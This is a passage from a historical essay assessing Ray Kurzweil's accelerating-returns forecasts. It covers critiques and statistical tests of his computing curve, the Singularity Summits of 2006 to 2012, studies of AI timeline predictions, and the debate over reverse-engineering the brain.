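The corrected derivation still fits his data poorly. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending, so both must rise at the same pace. The growth rate in the fitted formula rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2 percent a year, so spending on computation should also have grown only 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. Kurzweil put it at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. The model therefore implies spending of almost $280 billion in 1900, when the industry made mechanical calculators.

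Spending grew much faster than that, so each dollar must have bought less and less improvement. Kurzweil's equations don't include these diminishing returns. His theory explains why growth might accelerate, but it doesn't predict the acceleration he measured, so his forecast depends on the curve he fitted to the data.

In the appendix, Kurzweil suggested another way to derive the double exponential. If knowledge works like a network, he argued, its value grows somewhat faster than its size, and adding this effect to the growth equation gives the same result. He also considered stronger feedback. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its square, for example, it becomes infinite at a definite date. He rejected such equations because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the double exponential matched his data. His computing curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, so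 it can't date the singularity by itself.

### Objections to the choice of points

Critics soon asked whether the curve depended on which machines Kurzweil chose. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) wondered whether he was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves". Lanier pointed out that a pessimist could similarly argue that space travel was winding down by drawing a line from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s.

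Kurzweil replied that the exponential trends get clearer with more points, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that a calculator from around 1901 could have better price-performance than the machines of 2001. That comparison shows that computers had improved enormously, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't show whether the doubling time had shrunk as smoothly as Kurzweil claimed.

Moravec (1998) also found that growth had sped up. His chart in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* covers 150 machines, about three times as many as Kurzweil used. The computing power of a $1,000 machine rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, so the doubling time fell from four years to two. Kurzweil's formula closely matches the second increase but gives about a six-thousandfold increase for the first. So Kurzweil's selection of machines did not create the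 upward bend, although it may have affected the details.

Lanier's objection is stronger against Kurzweil's other charts. One of them started with events such as the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups appeared, and ended with modern inventions, as if they were the same kind of thing. There is no rule for what counts as a milestone, and people remember more of the recent ones, so a chart like this could show acceleration even if there were none.

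*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* similarly charges that Kurzweil leaves out many whole technologies that have violated the law of accelerating returns. He had dealt with one such case, transportation, in his reply to Lanier, arguing that it had stopped improving quickly because communication was meeting many of the needs that used to require travel. In the same reply he wrote that it is "specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially. He wrote this in July 2001, four months after first publishing the essay, which made its claim about all of technology. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, and the hardware dates require nothing more.

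### Objections to the shape of the curve

Another objection is that the latest part of any exponential curve looks nearly vertical on an ordinary scale, wherever the graph ends. Kevin Kelly made this point in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. In the version in Veneer Magazine, he imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the same graph in the 1700s and concluding that the singularity was happening then. Kurzweil (2006) answered in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, and didn't mean a point of infinite growth.

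Kurzweil found the hardware dates by working out when the curve would cross a fixed target. Franklin would have gotten the same answer if he had known the target and the correct growth rate. Kelly is right that we can't infer timing from a curve's steepness on a graph, but the hardware dates don't depend on steepness.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, argues that ever-shorter doublings soon lead to absurdity. He takes Kurzweil to mean that progress will double in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, so infinitely many doublings would occur before 2030. This is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's claims about progress in general. In his formula for computing, the doubling time shrinks much more slowly, by about 1.2 percent a year. It never reaches zero and would still be about four months in 2100.

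A more serious question is whether the whole curve will flatten. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who helped review the 2005 book for the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that all natural processes that grow exponentially are in fact following S-curves. He estimated that only about a tenfold increase remains after the "knee", where Kurzweil expects growth to take off.

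Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new one takes over each time and keeps the overall trend exponential. The disagreement was therefore about whether the series of technologies has an S-curve of its own. Lanier had raised the same possibility with the example of dinosaurs, which grew ever larger in competition with one another until the process stopped. Kurzweil answered that greater size doesn't always help an animal, whereas cheaper computing always helps its users. That gives people a reason to keep trying to make computers cheaper, but doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

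Modis's limit seems too strict for computing, though. A factor of ten is just over three doublings, which took only three or four years at the pace Nordhaus measured for the 1990s. If the knee was anywhere near 2005, growth should have almost stopped before the end of that decade. Modis had a better case in *The Singularity Myth*, where he criticized Kurzweil for not checking his data carefully and not estimating the uncertainties. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* lists the sources for the 2005 version of the chart, which include magazine articles and several online chronologies of computer history.

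### Tests with other data

Nordhaus provides the best independent check on the computing data, with measurements that go back to arithmetic done by hand. He found a major break in the trend around World War II. Kurzweil told the Computer History Museum that his own chart showed a smooth progression for 110 years, with no visible effect from the world wars or the Great Depression.

If the speedup came mostly from a single break, the data support two rates of growth more than one rate that keeps rising, and they give less reason to expect another speedup after 2000. Nordhaus's figures for the decades after 1970 include a later speedup, but they are more uneven than Kurzweil's formula.

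The two also disagree about the total gain. Nordhaus estimated that computers had improved on manual computing by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Kurzweil's formula implies a gain of about 250 trillion between 1900 and 2000 alone. In the 2009 interview, Kurzweil himself described the gain over the last century as trillionfold. The measures differ, so the figures can't be expected to match exactly, but the formula is probably too steep over the whole century.

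Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested Kurzweil's double exponential in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They took six series from Koh and Magee's database, covering data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each measured with and without cost. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-setting technologies of each period, so that the result wouldn't depend on which ordinary machines the database included.

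They fitted four types of curve to each series:

- a plain exponential, with a constant doubling time;
- two exponentials joined at a break;
- Kurzweil's double exponential;
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date.

They rejected the plain exponential for all six series. This confirms the part of Kurzweil's claim that sounds boldest, that doubling times had shortened. Their test allowed for errors in neighboring years tending to be similar, which simple line fitting ignores.

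Nagy and colleagues couldn't say which of the other three curves was best, and they allowed that Kurzweil's might still give the best predictions. The double exponential did worse than the hyperbola for four of the six series on a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, but the differences were too small for a firm ranking. The curves lie close together over the period with data but "diverge wildly" after it. A good fit to the twentieth century therefore can't justify Kurzweil's later dates, which depend most on the type of curve.

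A hyperbola can fit the data well and still predict something impossible, in this case an infinitely fast machine. If computing has followed a hyperbola, the trend has to break at some point. The estimated dates for infinite speed were too uncertain to be useful. The paper also describes a practical limit that could come first, the cost of a chip factory, which was doubling every three years.

Béla Nagy and Kurzweil both spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, lists Nagy's talk as "More than Moore: Comparing Forecasts of Technological Progress". In 2013 Nagy and colleagues published a test of several such laws on cost data for 62 technologies. They made each forecast using only the data up to a given year, then compared it with what happened next. This is a tougher test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because the forecaster can't adjust the curve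 to the outcome.

The main competitor to Moore's law was Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the result that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction. These results support Kurzweil's general method, since costs in many industries fall steadily enough to extrapolate. But the tests used a version of Moore's law with a constant rate of improvement, so they don't support his assumption that the rate keeps rising.

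The errors grew with the length of the forecast. In the 2013 test, the square root of the logarithmic error rose in a straight line, so the logarithmic error grew roughly with the square of the number of years. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) developed a way to calculate the likely size of such errors in advance. They treated each technology's cost as a random walk, which falls at a steady average rate but changes by an unpredictable amount each year. Using 53 technologies, they showed that one formula describes the spread of forecast errors for many technologies and time spans. Their method forecasts a range of possible costs that widens with time. Kurzweil published single years, each preceded by "around", for milestones up to six decades away.

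## 2006 to 2012: the Singularity Summits

In May 2006, a year after Kurzweil's book came out, the Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University. Kurzweil was the lead speaker. The others included Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun, whose robot car had won a race across the Mojave Desert the year before. The announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, gave each speaker a question. Kurzweil's was whether the singularity would come gradually or suddenly and how humans would stay in control, which assumed that it would come. Hofstadter had a more open question, how likely it was that "superminds" would eclipse humanity in the next few decades.

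### Tickets, venues and the sale

The Summit was held in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008, then alternated between New York and the Bay Area. In 2007 a ticket cost $50, including two lunches and a reception. Emerson (2007), the institute's director, explained in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that such events normally cost hundreds of dollars and that he wanted a large audience. About 600 people came, according to Bailey's (2007) report for Reason magazine, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*

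In 2009, more than 800 people came to the Summit at the 92nd Street Y in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498 (Myers 2009, *Machine Intelligence*, Forbes). At full price, 800 tickets would bring in about $400,000 before costs, so the Summit had become a possible source of income as well as publicity. Myers put Thiel's donations to the institute at more than $100,000.

The audience came largely from the technology industry. At the 2012 Summit, Hamdan Azhar, who wrote Mic's *Human Immortality*, saw mostly white men between 20 and 40 with some technical background. Two hedge fund managers told Myers that they had flown in from London because the singularity mattered to their long-term investments.

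In December 2012, the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school for business leaders. Kurzweil had co-founded the school and was its chancellor. The sale included the name "Singularity Institute" and the web domain. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, said in the announcement (Singularity University, 2012) that the word "singularity" had taken on a broader meaning since 2000. He planned to spend the money on technical research and was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The institute became MIRI the next year.

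### Why a worried institute promoted an optimist

The institute's staff thought that advanced AI could end in disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there, told the San Francisco Chronicle before the first Summit that the outcome could be "very, very good" or "very, very bad", depending on whether people handled it correctly (the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces part of the article). Kurzweil, the main attraction, acknowledged dangers but expected things to go well.

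Emerson held the event because only a small group of scientists knew about the problem, while they still had "temporary but powerful leverage" over the outcome. To reach more people he needed a famous speaker, and Kurzweil was the most famous available. In 2009 the host introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there, and The New Atlantis (2009) saw some truth in that, though its blogger was otherwise unimpressed. A speaker from the 2006 event called it "Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Summit" on Boing Boing (2007).

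Both sides expected machines to surpass people, probably within decades, and disagreed mainly about how much work it would take to make that safe. In 2012 the audience heard both views. Muehlhauser said that general AI was unlikely to suit human goals by default, and that "the key to saving the world" was new mathematics for making it friendly. Kurzweil told a man in his sixties that they both had "a very good chance of making it through" to a time when medicine would add a year to life expectancy every year.

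Some people who came for the optimism disliked the warnings. Dick Lepre, who wrote about the 2006 Summit on Daily Kos, was "stunned" by how fearful many of the speakers and listeners were, and suspected them of technophobia.

### How speakers presented the curve

Lepre's account gives a fair idea of how a listener heard the argument in 2006. Within about 20 years, brain scanning would show how the brain works. Moore's law would continue, ordinary silicon would be enough, and AI software would keep improving. Together these would produce a computer that thinks like a person but far faster.

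When others suggested later dates, Kurzweil cited the Human Genome Project. As Lepre remembered it, scientists had sequenced 1 percent of the genome halfway through a 15-year schedule and finished the other 99 percent in the next five years. Going from 1 to 100 percent takes 6.6 doublings, so steady exponential growth can produce such a fast finish. But the biologists could tell they had done 1 percent because they knew roughly how long the genome was, whereas nobody in 2006 knew what fraction of the software for human-level AI already existed.

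In 2007 Kurzweil spoke by video link. He predicted that within 15 years (by 2022) a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate a human brain, and that AI would arrive before 2030.

Kurzweil brought new data to the 2008 Summit. The graphs in his book mostly stopped around 2002, and he had extended them to 2007. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, came away thinking that progress in information technology was still accelerating. The new points were a fair test of whether computing was still getting cheaper quickly, but five years is too short to show acceleration. Kurzweil's formula gives a 21-fold improvement from 2002 to 2007, while a constant doubling time of 1.2 years gives an 18-fold improvement. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in comparing one computer with another.

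That year Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, described a series of technologies that he expected to keep Moore's law going until at least 2020, along with some ideas for extending it further. Two months earlier, at Intel's own conference, his colleague Michael Garner had named some of the candidates, including three-dimensional transistors and new materials to replace silicon in the part of the transistor that carries current (Intel 2008). Like Moore in 1975, Rattner based his forecast on the causes of progress rather than on a line fitted to past data. That makes his date easier to trust, although it also limited his forecast to about 12 years.

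Exponential growth in computing took up less of the Summits than their reputation suggests. According to The New Atlantis, it came up on the first day of the 2009 Summit only in Kurzweil's "boilerplate remarks". He gave a full talk on it the next day, and Béla Nagy compared ways of forecasting technology. But no talk title in the programmes MIRI lists for 2010 to 2012 mentions Moore's law or exponential growth. Kurzweil's titles for those years are about building minds and passing the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a person in conversation. He still showed his graphs in 2012, but by then most speakers seem to have treated the hardware forecast as settled and moved on to other subjects.

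### The speakers' own dates

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the idea of the singularity, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger's report on the first Summit, quotes this prediction. On stage in 2008, Vinge said he expected the singularity by 2030, "barring major human disasters", and he repeated that date in 2012.

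In the same 2008 interview, he said that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed", because rapid change makes the future too hard to predict. He advised planners to compare scenarios instead. His date of 2030 was therefore probably a personal judgment rather than a trendline projection, so he didn't need to revise it each time somebody published new data on chips.

Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, had his own AI company, Novamente. Early in 2007, while criticizing some of Kurzweil's predictions, Goertzel (2007) said it was much easier to predict what will happen than when, noting that Microsoft couldn't tell how long the next version of Windows would take. That September he gave a Summit talk called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". He had given a "Ten Years" version in 2006, and The New Atlantis reported that in 2009 he told the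 audience he had seven years left.

Goertzel kept to 2016 as the date got closer, which most forecasters don't do. But his forecast depended on the field really trying, which he said required money and programmers. It is hard to say how much effort would have been enough, so we can't learn much about his plan from the missed date.

Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur, left himself less room. In 2007 he said that AI would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five". At the same Summit the sociologist James Hughes expected "sentient, self-willed, greater-than-human machine minds" to be very likely within fifty years, according to the abstract of Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*

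Writers often credit Rattner with forecasting that machines will catch up with people by 2050. He spoke about this at Intel's conference in August 2008, two months before the Summit. Intel's headline was that the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050, but in the text below it, Intel wrote that it expected technology to bring them "much closer together". Rattner himself was more cautious than the headline. He mentioned "speculation" that machines could overtake people in their ability to reason, and gave no year for it in the passage Intel quotes.

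| Speaker | Forecast | Year | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | AI "quite likely" | 2012 | Missed |
| Goertzel | A positive singularity, with enough effort | 2016 | Missed |
| Voss | AI "almost certainly" | 2017 | Missed |
| Rattner | Moore's law still working | At least 2020 | Roughly right |
| Kurzweil | Machines surpass human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge | Singularity | 2030 | Open |
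| Rattner | Humans and machines much closer together | 2050 | Open |
| Hughes | Self-willed minds beyond human level | 2057 | Open |

Rattner's 2020 date is only roughly right. Chip makers were still adding transistors then, but Intel itself had fallen behind schedule. His is the only date in the table that concerns hardware alone. The two people whose predictions failed were both building AI systems, so working on the problem didn't make them better at predicting when it would be solved. Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates look much less eccentric now than they did in 2009. Ariel Rabkin, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, told Myers that researchers were "nowhere close" to human-level AI and that none of his colleagues had ever mentioned the singularity.

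### The dissenters

Stanford had hosted a similar symposium in 2000 on whether "spiritual machines" would replace humanity. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, nobody on the panel seemed to think that Moore's law would end. Hofstadter admitted that this was partly because the panel included no serious opponents. The Summits were better at including opponents, although several of these critics accepted more of the idea than one might expect.

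Hofstadter was one of these. At the first Summit he used his own cartoons to argue against Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers, as *short attention span theater* (2006) describes. But he also thought it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to examine the singularity seriously. The blog post *Is the singularity near?* calls this demand for rigor Hofstadter's best point. It describes Kurzweil as perhaps the most rigorous speaker apart from Thrun, but still finds little "science" in his ideas.

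Documenting the Coming Singularity (2010) reports two other complaints from Hofstadter. He thought technological growth might follow an S-curve, and he told American Scientist that nobody seemed to be asking "Is this good?" The second complaint was unfair to the institute, whose researchers mainly asked that question, and fits the enthusiasts better.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT agreed in 2007 that machines with general intelligence would come. "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'", he told the audience (goatchurch, 2007, *The Panasonic Professor*). He objected to the idea of a single event. He said Hollywood takes the present world and adds one new thing. Parisians who saw the first hot-air balloons in 1783 could not have foreseen crowded skies or aircraft noise. By the time general AI arrives, many people may have brain implants, so there might be no clear line to cross between people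 and machines.

Corwin (2007) recounts in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* that Brooks also thought AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as somebody was to build a 747 in the backyard without meaning to. If software requires deliberate design, fast hardware alone won't make a computer intelligent. And if the change is gradual, people could agree on every measurement and still disagree by decades about when the singularity happened.

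Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating outside computing. He said that world economic output had grown by a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration. Kurzweil replied, as he had to Lanier, that he was mostly talking about information technology. He added that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far better iMac cost $1,149.

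Kurzweil is right that growth figures understate such gains. But his example is another computer, and Norvig was asking about everything else. If computers can improve that much without a visible change in economic growth, cheaper computing doesn't automatically speed up the rest of society.

Norvig also gave an example of a forecast that greatly underestimated progress. In a 1986 novel by Arthur C. Clarke, set some 1,500 years in the future, a starship's library holds a few billion pages and only one person can search it at a time. Twenty years after the novel came out, Google stored tens of billions of pages and served tens of thousands of people at once.

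The science journalist John Horgan was the sharpest critic at the 2008 Summit. He said progress had been flat in nuclear fusion, infectious disease, cancer, gene therapy and mental illness. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology improves exponentially, but said that fields do so once they become information sciences, as medicine was starting to. This reply makes the theory hard to disprove, because Kurzweil can wait until a field speeds up before calling it an information science.

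Thiel, one of the Summit's founders, also had doubts about technological progress. In 2009 he told the audience that the financial crisis was really a technology crisis. Lenders make loans because they expect growth, he argued, so a severe credit crisis means that the growth they expected did not come. He and the economist Tyler Cowen spoke about stagnation in 2011. Cowen had just published *The Great Stagnation*, which argued that American growth had slowed since the 1970s because the easy gains were gone. He debated the subject with the institute's Michael Vassar.

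The psychologist Steven Pinker spoke in 2012 about the historical decline of violence. He didn't mention the singularity, although he had said in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason" to believe in one. Kurzweil spoke next and presented Pinker's data as more evidence for accelerating returns. Azhar asked him afterwards whether health and wealth would keep improving after the singularity, and Kurzweil said, "They will." Azhar saw that if the singularity is a point past which forecasting fails, nobody can extend today's trends beyond it.

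### Armstrong and Sotala count the predictions

The most useful criticism came from inside the movement. At the 2012 Summit, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute presented a study of how well people had predicted AI (*How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong 2012). His co-author, Kaj Sotala, worked at the Singularity Institute. Two Singularity Institute researchers had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

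Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported in *How We're Predicting AI* that predictions were often fifty years apart and that seven dates fell after 2100. But about a third of the forecasters (34 of 95) expected AI 16 to 25 years after they made their prediction. A cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove the forecaster wrong during their career.

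The pattern is weak evidence for that explanation, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. If forecasts were spread evenly over the next fifty years, a fifth of them would fall in any ten-year window. The two also found a similar pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and took this as a sign that newer forecasters might be making the same mistakes. But that comparison is flawed because the failed group leaves out many of the longer forecasts. A prediction made in 1990, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 22 years away.

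Armstrong's explanation for the poor record is more convincing than the statistics. Experts predict best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, and most AI forecasters do neither. He also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that gets done if enough people spend enough time on it, like making a blockbuster film, and a forecaster can estimate it from similar projects. Insight is a new idea, and nobody knows when one will come. Moore's law is grind, so a forecaster who says "Moore's law, hence AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has predicted faster computers without explaining how anyone will make them intelligent.

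Armstrong and Sotala used Bostrom's 1998 paper as an example of this type of argument. That is a little harsh, since Bostrom said his date for the software was a guess. They put Kurzweil's 1999 book among the better efforts because he built a model and made interim predictions that people could check.

As an example of insight, Armstrong asked whether anyone wanted to guess when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Armstrong and Sotala noted in the paper that mathematicians seldom try to predict such dates. But the two categories may overlap, because more computing power may bring insights sooner if computers can help to find them. Moravec had argued something similar in the 1970s, when he wanted faster machines so that researchers could test more ideas.

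Armstrong thought that whole brain emulation, copying a particular brain into a computer, came closest to needing only steady work, without new ideas. Even so, simulations by his colleague Anders Sandberg spread the possible dates over the entire century. Armstrong therefore advised widening every estimate in both directions, since someone could also have a crucial idea tomorrow. Asked for his own view, he gave an 80 percent chance that AI would take between 5 and 100 years, arriving between 2017 and 2112. This range follows from his argument, though the audience laughed at it.

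One of the paper's main findings, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, was later found to rest on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

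Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's profession.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but general-AI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years, and futurists were almost as likely as general-AI researchers to expect it then. Both groups tended to speak at the Summits, so someone who sat through the talks would have thought the field expected AI sooner than it did.

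The database probably leans the same way, because, as MIRI later noted, people who think AI is near are more likely to publish a prediction about it. Open Philanthropy saw another reason for caution in Katja Grace's chart of the predictions. The median forecast had moved later by about a year per calendar year, so AI stayed roughly the same number of years away. That was a good reason to discount the forecasts as a group, but it couldn't show that AI would always stay that far off.

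### Religion and the Rapture

Critics often compared the singularity to a religion. The science fiction writer Ken MacLeod called it "the Rapture of the Nerds", after the belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. Horgan told the 2008 Summit that its supporters used "rhetoric that is more appropriate to religion than science". In a 2009 New York Times interview quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz said that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture. The New Atlantis blogger compared Kurzweil's closing remarks that year to a king coming down after the play to give judgment.

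In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traced the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, in which believers leave a flawed world behind and get perfect new bodies. The parallel is real. Kurzweil did expect to escape death, and the man who asked him in 2012 whether they would make it wanted to know if they would live long enough to escape it too.

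One version of the charge, which Kevin Kelly named the "Maes-Garreau law", is that forecasters put the arrival of AI just before their own deaths, in time to be saved. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 percent) fell within five years of the expected death. Whatever they hoped, most forecasters did not simply choose the last date that would save them.

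The comparison with religion continued long after the Summits. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker treats the singularity as a promise of salvation for the technology industry and argues that Kurzweil was wrong to expect exponential growth to continue. The first argument may explain why people believed the forecast and why so few of them checked it, but a forecast that people want to believe can still be right. Whether the second argument is correct depends on how fast computing and AI have improved.

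The Summits also directly affected AI research. At the 2010 event, Demis Hassabis spoke about combining neuroscience with machine learning, and Shane Legg spoke about measuring intelligence. They were starting an AI company, DeepMind, and needed an investor who would take the goal of general AI seriously. They reached Thiel through the Summit, and he became one of their first backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

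## 2001 to 2026: the plan to get the software by copying the brain

Kurzweil accepted that fast hardware alone would not be enough, so his 2001 essay also had to explain where the software would come from. His main answer was to copy the brain by reverse engineering it. He argued that although evolution took billions of years to produce the brain's design, engineers can examine the finished product and work out how it functions.

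### From brain scans to software

The work would start with a scan detailed enough to show every connection. Kurzweil thought the easiest method was to freeze the brain of someone close to death, cut it into very thin slices and examine each one. He mentioned a plan at Carnegie Mellon to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometers (billionths of a meter), which he considered almost good enough. He expected that by about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of a living brain and scan it.

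Researchers would then model the brain's several hundred regions one at a time. Kurzweil's best example was a program by Lloyd Watts that reproduces part of the human hearing system. It sends sound along five parallel paths, as the brain does, and can locate and identify sounds in real time.

Engineers would extract the principles from models like this. Each brain region repeats the same wiring patterns many times, so they wouldn't need to copy every connection. They could work out what a pattern does and write a program that does the same thing. Kurzweil and Moravec thought this would take about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons could theoretically perform. Finally, the engineers would run the programs on the new hardware and combine them with methods AI researchers already had.

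Watts's program shows that the approach can work, but hearing, like Moravec's retina, is a favorable case. Researchers knew what signal comes in and roughly what the early stages do with it, but they didn't know this about the regions that plan or reason. Kurzweil expected complete maps of the human brain in the 2020s without counting how many regions researchers had modeled or how quickly they were adding new ones.

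Kurzweil also described a route that needed much less neuroscience. He predicted that neural networks, programs that learn from examples and loosely resemble networks of brain cells, would help computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that the computers would then read all the world's literature. He spent about a paragraph on this idea and called brain scanning the "most compelling scenario". Trained networks turned out to be the route that worked, but the arguments of the following decade were mostly about the brain.

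### The size of the design

At the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, Kurzweil estimated how much software the brain's design amounts to. He started from the human genome because the instructions for growing a brain have to fit inside it.

- The genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four types and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes (750 million, to be exact).
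- Much of it repeats, so a compression program could shrink it to about 50 million bytes without losing anything.
- About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
- At 25 bytes per line, this is a million lines of code.

Kurzweil had made the argument before with other figures. The version of his reply to Lanier that Edge published as *One Half an Argument* gives 23 million bytes of useful information for the whole genome, and his reply to Kelly gives 30 to 100 million. The differences hardly matter here, because even the highest figure gives only two million lines by the same method.

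A finished brain contains far more information than its design. With 100 billion neurons, it takes about 37 bits to record where one connection leads. For 100 trillion connections, that comes to about 460 trillion bytes, or 18 million times Kurzweil's figure for the design. Because the genome can't hold a list that long, it holds rules for growing the connections instead. Kurzweil thought this growth starts out partly random and then organizes itself.

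The biologist PZ Myers read news reports of the talk and objected that development adds information that the genome does not contain. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse engineer the brain from the genome. He said he had used the genome only to estimate the maximum complexity of the design, because some people thought it would take trillions of lines of code. He also said that he had predicted success within two decades, not one as Myers had reported.

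Neither point satisfied the biologist Myers. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, he compared the argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word contain very little information. Someone who builds a perfect copy of the processor still has to get the software from somewhere. Myers didn't care whether the predicted time was one decade or two, but he complained that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much researchers knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning. He asked why, without those numbers, the prediction couldn't just as well be 5 years or 50.

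The processor analogy works well for what people learn after birth, because experience puts information into a brain from outside, much as programmers do with a computer. But Kurzweil had already accepted this in 2001, when he wrote that contact with the world makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design.

The analogy is weaker for the design itself. Most of what happens in an embryo follows from the genome, the egg and the laws of chemistry, even though the cells interact in complicated ways. A short program can likewise produce long, intricate output. Kurzweil's limit of 25 million bytes therefore seems roughly right for the inborn design, but those bytes are instructions for a living cell, which already has the machinery to carry them out. To run the design on a computer, a programmer would have to simulate that machinery or write the design in some other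 form, and nobody knows how many lines of code that would take.

A program can also be short and still be very hard to find. A modern encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, but nobody can find one by trying every possibility. Even if the brain's design fits into a million lines of code, that doesn't tell us when anyone will write them. Myers made the best point in the exchange when he asked for a starting point, a target and a rate. Kurzweil, whose two-decade forecast runs out in 2030, didn't supply them in his reply.

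### The complexity brake

In October 2011, a few days before that year's Summit in New York, Technology Review published "The Singularity Isn't Near" by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Allen had also founded a large brain-research institute in Seattle. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week later. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long passages from both articles.

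Allen and Greaves began by arguing that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law, only a claim that past rates of progress predict future ones. Such laws, they wrote, "will work until they don't." Kurzweil answered that the laws of thermodynamics also describe the combined effect of many unpredictable events. The behavior of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict where one molecule will go. He thought the overall cost of computing was predictable in the same way, even though individual technology projects are not.

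This is a reasonable defense of the hardware forecasts, since the costs of many technologies fall fairly steadily. But unlike gas molecules, which behave the same way in every decade, engineers may run out of ideas or money. The defense also doesn't help with the software, because nobody had a curve for the growth of knowledge about the brain.

The second premise was that faster computers are not enough and that the software has to become smarter too. Kurzweil agreed, but he thought software was improving just as quickly. He cited a 2010 report to the US president about a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Of this 43-million-fold gain, a factor of about 1,000 came from faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 from better algorithms. Better algorithms alone doubled the speed about once a year.

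This was the closest either side came to a measured rate for software, but it measured how fast programs solved a problem that people already knew how to solve. In 2011 nobody knew how to write a program with human-level intelligence, even one that took 82 years to answer a question.

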